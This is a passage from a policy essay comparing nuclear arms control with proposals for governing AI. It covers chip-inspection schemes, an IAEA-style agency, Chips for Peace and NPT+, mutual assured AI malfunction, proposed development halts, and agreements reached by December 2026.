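The prediction about AI rests on weaker evidence than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, electricity and communications, and they describe AI as a technology of this kind. They say that including these technologies would have made their theory look better, because no treaty limits any of them, but that states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of a treaty on electricity is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do about a technology that frightened them. The prediction also concerns military uses of AI. Several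 works in Hatz's review propose monitoring the chips and data centres that companies use to train the largest models, and inspectors might find that easier.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about what states do instead of what they own. The ban on using poison gas worked partly this way, because soldiers know when someone has gassed them. But other countries can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that rivals may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other uses of AI. Biden and Xi's statement that humans should control nuclear weapons was a rule about behaviour. Neither side had to accept inspections to make it, so neither can easily check that the other is keeping to it.

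### Private developers, no Hiroshima and no obvious plateau

In their study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI differs from early nuclear technology in seven ways, and that the circumstances of the 1940s differed from today's in four more. Not all of these differences make AI harder to govern. They wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests conflict less. The claim about interests looks less secure since China suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024. AI research has also been more public, so people outside government can judge it better than outsiders in the 1940s could judge Groves's secret forecasts about uranium, though open research also spreads the technology.

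Private companies develop most AI and, in Zaidi and Dafoe's view, will keep advancing it whatever governments do. Nuclear technology, by contrast, was owned and funded by governments in its first decades. Nixon could limit launchers by signing a treaty because his government owned them, but a president who promised to limit AI would first have to make companies comply. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that the American armed forces now rely heavily on civilian innovation, so a government may fear that strict rules for companies will make it lose a military lead. AI experts also have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes had, although some nuclear experts had interested employers too, since Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND worked for the Air Force.

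The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can cover privately owned technology, although private ownership makes it more complicated. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets, but governments still got inspectors into civilian plants. As with chemicals, a government needs control over AI at home before it can make promises about it abroad. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

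No event has shown the danger of AI as clearly as Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons. Everyone could see what the bomb did to a city, and it arrived at the end of a catastrophic war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the danger of AI accidents is subtler and more theoretical, and can sound far-fetched. Some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human survival, so rival governments may not agree on what they are trying to prevent.

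This difference probably matters less than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union both thought the bomb was terrible but still could not agree on how to control it. The biologists at Asilomar acted before any accident, though they had much less at stake than a government does. A disaster might make people take AI more seriously, but it could also lead governments to compete harder, as Deudney came to fear the use of a nuclear weapon would.

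More troubling, Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which AI would stop bringing further strategic advantage. With nuclear weapons, once a country has a secure second strike, more warheads add little, as McNamara's planners found. Such a country can let its rival have somewhat more warheads, and it can remain secure even if the rival hides a few dozen. If AI has no such level, the gain from secretly breaking a limit stays large, and inspectors have to catch cheating more reliably before a deal is worth the risk.

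Both superpowers built far past the nuclear plateau, so it did not produce restraint by itself. But it made limits safer to accept once governments wanted them. Negotiators on AI may not be able to rely on a similar plateau, so a rough balance like the one in SALT I would reassure them less.

The remaining differences also mostly count against copying nuclear arrangements:

- **Economic value.** In 1946 hardly anyone earned a living from atomic energy, so an international authority could have taken over the dangerous work without seizing an industry. AI is already a major commercial technology.
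- **Ease of copying.** A state that stole a bomb design still had to produce uranium or plutonium. Someone who steals the files of a trained AI model can copy and run it without repeating the training. Hatz reports that researchers who want to control chips accept this as a limit on their approach.
- **Safety.** A bomb does not adapt to its surroundings, and its owner knows roughly what it will do. AI systems are harder to predict, so an agreement about who may have them would not make them safe.
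- **Verification.** Governments could monitor nuclear tests and silos from a distance, and could control nuclear materials without disrupting much other industry.

### Eight doublings in one negotiation

The SALT talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements about 30 months later. AI could change a great deal during negotiations of that length.

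Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimate that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A two-hour time horizon means a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Public models reached a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, the latter measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

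At that rate, the time horizon would double about eight times in 30 months, a 256-fold increase. If models had a time horizon of 27 hours when talks began, they would have one of about 6,900 hours when talks ended, which is more than three years of full-time work. The rate may well change. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The table uses the November estimate and the slower long-run one.

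| Agreement | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Doublings at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 4 months | 1 | less than 1 |
| SALT I | 30 months | 8 | 4 |
| START I | 9 years | 30 | 15 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first bombs to entry into force | about 25 years | 83 | 43 |

The trend will surely slow before it reaches thirty doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about a billion, so the larger numbers are not forecasts. Even so, AI would probably change beyond recognition during a negotiation as long as the one that produced START I.

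The time horizon is also an imperfect measure of what governments care about. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Models do worse on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

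If a gap of that size stayed constant, progress on real work would keep pace with the tests but lag them by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam also argues that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continued, 30 months would bring fewer doublings in real work, but a few months of data from one company cannot show whether it will. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative method tried, while the time horizons themselves were less certain. The pace of improvement on these tests is therefore better established than what it means in practice.

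Arms control negotiators risk defining a limit that no longer matters by the time they sign. MIRVs had this effect on the launcher limits of SALT I, and AI negotiators might face several such changes in a single round of talks. Researchers have a similar problem. Hatz observes that earlier writers mostly compared AI with the bomb of the 1940s, while recent ones prefer comparisons with later treaties and agencies. Hatz suggests that the best comparison may change faster than anyone can study it.

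Negotiations do not have to take so long. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives took about as long as one doubling, but they left out verification. Preparing in advance can also save time, as it did for the 1963 test ban and START. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) therefore recommends starting the technical work on verifying AI limits now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. This lesson transfers well to AI because it does not depend on missiles and computer programs being alike.

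### The case against the comparison

Critics object to the influence of nuclear analogies as well as to loose comparisons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that these analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She knows the nuclear history, having written a book on American leadership of the nonproliferation regime.

Critics of the comparison can make a strong case from the differences above. A nuclear weapon has one destructive purpose, while AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, which no treaty has ever limited. Terms such as "proliferation" suggest a few states with a few countable objects, which poorly describes software that thousands of companies use. Someone who thinks in those terms may propose an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Hatz found that most writers who discuss that model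 stress how badly it fits.

The comparison may also do harm. Eoin McNamara, who thinks it has some value, warns that leaders who call AI an arms race intensify the competition and may encourage unsafe work. He notes that Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet effort to build nuclear weapons. A government that sees AI as the new atomic bomb may conclude that it must develop it before its rivals do. If officials concentrate on human extinction, they may neglect more ordinary dangers, such as disinformation or the failure of AI systems that run power grids.

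Hatz replies that critics judge the comparison only as a source of policies to copy. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and learning that requires a close comparison. Röhrlich adds that critics oversimplify the nuclear case when they say, as they often do, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. Most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay, and governments and experts drew it through years of argument. The line for AI may likewise depend partly on rules that nobody has written yet, so Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone may describe present difficulties rather than a permanent fact.

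These replies answer the charge that nuclear history is irrelevant to AI, but they are less effective against the charge that the comparison makes rivals more hostile. Hatz points out that policymakers already use the comparison, but that is a reason to correct them rather than encourage them. The comparison's effect depends a lot on how much of the history they know. An official who knows only that there was an arms race may conclude that the country should hurry, while one who remembers how soon the Soviet Union caught up with American MIRVs may ask whether a lead will last.

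Nuclear history may be most useful to negotiators in deciding what to count. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed on a single number, how many inspections to allow each year. The two sides failed to agree on that number, but they could bargain over it because they already agreed on what a nuclear explosion was and roughly how to detect one. Governments that wanted to limit AI would first have to agree on what counts as a dangerous system and what evidence would show that someone had built one.

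## AI agreements modelled on nuclear arms control

Most proposals for an AI treaty rely on counting the chips needed to train a system, which avoids the problem of defining a dangerous one. The largest models take many thousands of specialised chips, and somebody has to manufacture, ship and house them. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style governance might suit AI if AI posed serious risks, took substantial resources to acquire and depended on physical assets that outsiders could monitor. The proposals therefore treat compute, meaning chips and data centres, much as nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium.

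People were comparing AI with nuclear weapons before there was any AI hardware that inspectors could count. In the 2000s, some writers expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs would design ever better successors, and argued about whether governments could slow it down. Sceptics said competition between countries would defeat any attempt, and pointed to the failures of nuclear nonproliferation. Shulman (2009) addressed this objection in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* by examining how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

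### Baker's case for inspecting chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues in detail that governments could check an AI treaty. The scheme covers only very large training runs in data centres, and would work roughly like this:

1. Governments declare where their data centres are and how many advanced chips each one holds, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material.
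2. Inspectors count the chips and check that nobody has tampered with a mechanism built into them, such as a log of what each chip has done.
3. Inspectors use the logs to find out whether a training run followed the rules. One rule might require a developer to stop training if a model became too good at cyberattacks.
4. Governments look for chips that have gone to undeclared sites. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so shipments should be easier to trace than uranium.

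Baker then considers who would object and whether governments overcame similar objections in nuclear agreements. Companies and armed forces would worry about revealing secrets. But nearly every country has told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) where its nuclear plants are, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. New START inspectors counted warheads while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Inspections would also cost money and interrupt work, though Baker roughly estimates that they would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear plants.

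Another objection is that governments have no precedent for such checks and may lack the legal power to carry them out. The IAEA had the same difficulty. It began with research reactors, extended its inspections to all declared plants during the 1960s, and started looking for hidden ones in the 1990s.

The argument depends on two preparations, which Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers would have to develop affordable checks that do not expose what the chips are computing. Governments would have to set up a first, incomplete system with powers they could expand quickly when the chance came. Governments expanded the IAEA's powers after 1991, when they discovered that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

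Researchers have started to develop ways to check compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world, instead of each chip, to gather evidence of how its owner used the computers. The method does not cover undeclared computers. IAEA inspections started with the same gap. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret plants, which the standard inspections missed. Tips about hidden plants seem to have come mainly from national intelligence agencies.

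Finding a hidden data centre could be harder still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests monitoring electricity use, and compares this with environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for particles of nuclear material around a suspected plant. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent. A particle of highly enriched uranium shows what a site has made, but heavy electricity use shows only that a building may hold many computers.

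According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but few countries have tested them, and successful cheating would not appear in the record. For 2021, the IAEA had still not finished checking for undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 countries under its strictest agreements.

A bigger problem is that Baker's precedents come from different agreements. Countries without nuclear weapons opened their whole nuclear industry to inspectors. The superpowers opened missile bases and a few factory gates to each other, but neither opened an entire industry that both its economy and its armed forces relied on. An AI treaty between the United States and China might require each to open such an industry. Baker's precedents show that governments have overcome each obstacle in some agreement, but not that two rivals would overcome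 all of them at once.

More efficient training would weaken the scheme even if the inspections worked. Suppose a treaty covers training runs that use more than 10,000 chips, and every year better methods halve the number needed to reach a given ability. A model that takes 40,000 chips when governments sign the treaty would take only 5,000 three years later, and the treaty would no longer cover it. Baker recommends lowering the threshold as methods improve. But inspectors would then have to visit more and more ordinary businesses, where they would see much that is unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a bomb.

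The other weak point is that people can copy a trained model. Chip controls can delay a country's first dangerous model but may do little once a copy of one is circulating.

### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for overseeing AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which opposes the idea. Such an agency would typically set safety standards, inspect data centres and report violations. It could run Baker's scheme, but somebody else would have to act on its reports.

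Accurate inspections could not save the nuclear agreement with Iran once the United States no longer wanted it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found Iran in violation, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Inspectors reported that Iran kept complying at first, but it complied less as American sanctions tightened. An AI agency would have even less support from the Security Council, because the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect, can both veto sanctions.

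The agency would also need to update its rules quickly. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate their exports of arms and dual-use technology. All members must agree to its decisions, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the list of controlled goods. The IAEA has been more flexible in some respects. Baker notes that it could adopt new inspection equipment by majority vote, but wider inspection rights needed each country's ratification, took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

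An AI agency would therefore probably need the power to lower its compute threshold without a new treaty. Governments may be reluctant to grant this power, because they would be agreeing to obey rules before seeing them. They would also argue over who should vote. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election, with attention to regional balance. Wasil and colleagues expect an AI body to need a similar compromise between the leading powers and everyone else. AI companies would want influence too, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that they might capture the agency meant to oversee them.

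### Chips for Peace and NPT+

Countries that accept limits usually want something in return. "Chips for Peace" (2024), a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz summarises, is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed outside.

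*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes a similar bargain called NPT+, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep the most advanced AI and agree on rules for its use. Other countries would agree not to develop it in return for compensation, which could include online access to the models. Great powers should find this easier to accept than limits on themselves, because it protects their position. Compliance would also be easier to check, since tracking chips across borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a rival does with them. Cheating would be less dangerous too, because the tenth country to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

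Countries that received reactors and training under Atoms for Peace kept the equipment and the knowledge, and could use that knowledge to work towards a bomb. An AI supplier can instead keep a model on its own computers, offer access over the internet, and cut off that access at any time. This makes the technology safer to share, but a country that had given up its own advanced AI would depend on the supplier's goodwill, which is a good reason to stay out of such a bargain. The same dependence might make the bargain easier to enforce, since dependence on the United States helped to stop Taiwan's weapons programme.

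Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such bargains to erode because excluded countries resent what they lose, companies want to sell to them, and great powers overlook violations by their friends. These pressures grow as people become less afraid. During the Cold War, Western governments strictly limited exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. After the rivalry ended, the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it.

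Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ might be enough if developers learned to build safe systems and had little to gain from riskier ones. But if every advance brought a further advantage at some risk, the powers that keep advanced AI could still race one another into a disaster. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise did not stop the nuclear powers from racing one another.

### Why rivals reject a plan that locks in a lead

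In RAND's *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), as Hatz reports, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to find any AI plan with that effect unfair. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be and what they would gain from restraint.

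The Non-Proliferation Treaty also locked in the nuclear powers' lead, yet most countries joined. The lesson therefore seems to apply mainly to a rival that expects to catch up and can block the plan. Weaker countries may accept an unequal treaty if it protects them from their neighbours or if refusing would do them too much harm.

China is a rival that can refuse an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose this lead comes from larger training runs. If both governments banned any run bigger than the largest American one so far, Washington would have reason to object, because the United States would have to stop expanding at once while China could continue for about seven months and draw level. If each country instead froze its training runs at their present size, the American lead would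 become permanent, which gives Beijing reason to object.

American sceptics already argue along these lines. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that China wants limits because it is behind, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. It also expects courts to make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party ensures that nobody in China complies. Given the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, the concern about cheating is reasonable and justifies insisting on good inspections. The argument about China's motive is weaker. Soviet leaders signed the ABM Treaty partly because they expected to lose a missile defence race, yet many Americans thought the treaty made their own country safer.

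SALT I suggests that rivals can reach an agreement without equal limits, since it left the Soviet Union ahead in launchers and the United States ahead in warheads. A comparable AI agreement might let the United States keep more compute while relaxing its export controls on China. But SALT I did not limit warheads, and the two countries then raced to add more of them. An AI agreement could similarly shift competition to whatever it leaves unrestricted.

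### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state, knowing this, would hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count MAIM as arms control. It would not fit Schelling and Halperin's definition, however, unless the rivals also cooperated, for example by agreeing on what would justify sabotage.

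Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival had attacked, so it would have to strike first. Some American generals favoured striking first in the 1940s, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but no president adopted that approach. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, but Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

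Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

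The objection about targets is less decisive than it looks, because a saboteur might not need to destroy everything. If the leader is only seven months ahead, a cyberattack that set it back six months would remove most of its lead. The lack of reliable intelligence is a stronger objection. In 1949 paper filters on an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, which gave Washington physical evidence of a single event. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts no similar evidence when somebody first builds a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people, and suggests that it may take time for anyone to realise the system exists. A government that could not tell how close its rival was might attack much too early or too late to make a difference.

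MAIM also conflicts with Baker's scheme, because inspectors need a list of data centres that a saboteur would also want. The superpowers could risk disclosing their missile bases because their submarines would survive an attack on those bases. A country whose AI industry depends on a few enormous data centres has no such reserve, so a believable threat of sabotage would give it a reason to hide them. Wallace raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan's survey of Soviet mines and plants.

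*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers another approach that does not depend on a treaty. It argues that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. In nuclear terms, this is closer to protecting one's own missiles than to threatening the other side's.

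### Halting development or sharing control of it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call on governments to halt dangerous advances until AI development can continue safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would let people keep using current, safe AI but limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Finke points out that such a cap would slow progress without stopping it, because developers would still find better methods and data.

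Emery-Xu and colleagues consider reviving the 1946 idea of an international monopoly, with one organisation controlling the most advanced AI. This would make inspection simpler, for the reason the Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave about uranium mines, but governments would have to take over or shut down work that large companies already do.

The historical record offers little support for either plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ABM Treaty comes fairly close, since nothing else could shield a city from missiles. But both superpowers could rely on retaliation instead, and there were serious doubts that the interceptors would work.

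Finke describes proposals to enforce a halt by having member states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. No nuclear treaty has a similar mechanism, though Deudney suggested that a global agency hold part of each country's missile launch codes. Such keys would avoid the dispute over vetoes that divided Baruch and Gromyko, because a member could act without a Security Council vote. A government is unlikely to accept this for computers that its armed forces use, since a rival could switch them off in a crisis. Finke assumes that no such system will be available.

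A halt also needs a way to end. Finke looked at agreements ranging from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has succeeded. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. This mattered less for nuclear weapons, because a cap on missiles could stay useful indefinitely. Most proposed limits on AI are meant to be temporary, since a permanent halt would also give up the benefits of better systems.

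A good condition for resuming is hard to write. Scher and colleagues would wait for an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI are effective. But governments might disagree with the experts they appointed, and companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of any test rather than its purpose. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements and objective standards, while researchers have no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

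Finke therefore recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with six under the ABM Treaty. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about four months, so this notice period would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

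New START suggests a problem with fixed periods, since Congress was already funding preparations for the end of the treaty's limits months before it expired. Finke likewise warns that AI developers could spend the last months of a halt preparing to expand. Governments would then have to decide whether to renew the halt when their companies were most ready to race.

### What governments had done by December 2026

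Actual agreements are much more modest. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

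The promise to share alerts resembles the 1963 hotline, which also limited no weapons. But the hotline connected the two governments most likely to fight each other, whereas neither of the leading AI powers has joined the Paris Call. The Paris Call also has companies as signatories, which no nuclear arms control treaty did, because governments owned the weapons. They include some of the companies that build the most capable models, but companies can presumably leave more easily than a country can leave a treaty.

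On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The nearest nuclear parallel is the UN Atomic Energy Commission of 1946, which had a formal mandate and initial support from both the United States and the Soviet Union but still deadlocked. Guterres's deadline could help if governments used it to agree on something small, such as how to report accidents.

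American chip controls have a more immediate effect than either appeal. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to get around limits on importing the chips. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centres entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

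The rule resembles CoCom more than it resembles arms control, because the United States imposed it on a rival without seeking its agreement. Nuclear suppliers also restricted exports after India's test in 1974, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members civilian technology in return for their restraint. The United States has adopted the denial of technology proposed in Chips for Peace, but not the bargain that accompanies it. The controls also cover the remote use of machines from another country, which nuclear suppliers never had to address because nobody could enrich uranium remotely.

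The United States could bargain with the controls, as it did with its missiles in Europe before the INF Treaty, but only if it were willing to relax them. Meanwhile, the controls give China a reason to develop its own chips, and if it succeeded, it would have less reason to accept foreign tracking of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American leverage depends partly on design software that other countries may learn to replace.

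Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the superpowers. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons is still the clearest case of the two governments agreeing on a rule for AI, but it covers only one use. At Shenzhen in November, three powers declared that they would hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits.

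Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time has come for AI arms control and point instead to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. A direct channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI accidents would be one example. It would not require either government to reveal its data centres, agree on who is ahead or decide what counts as a dangerous model.
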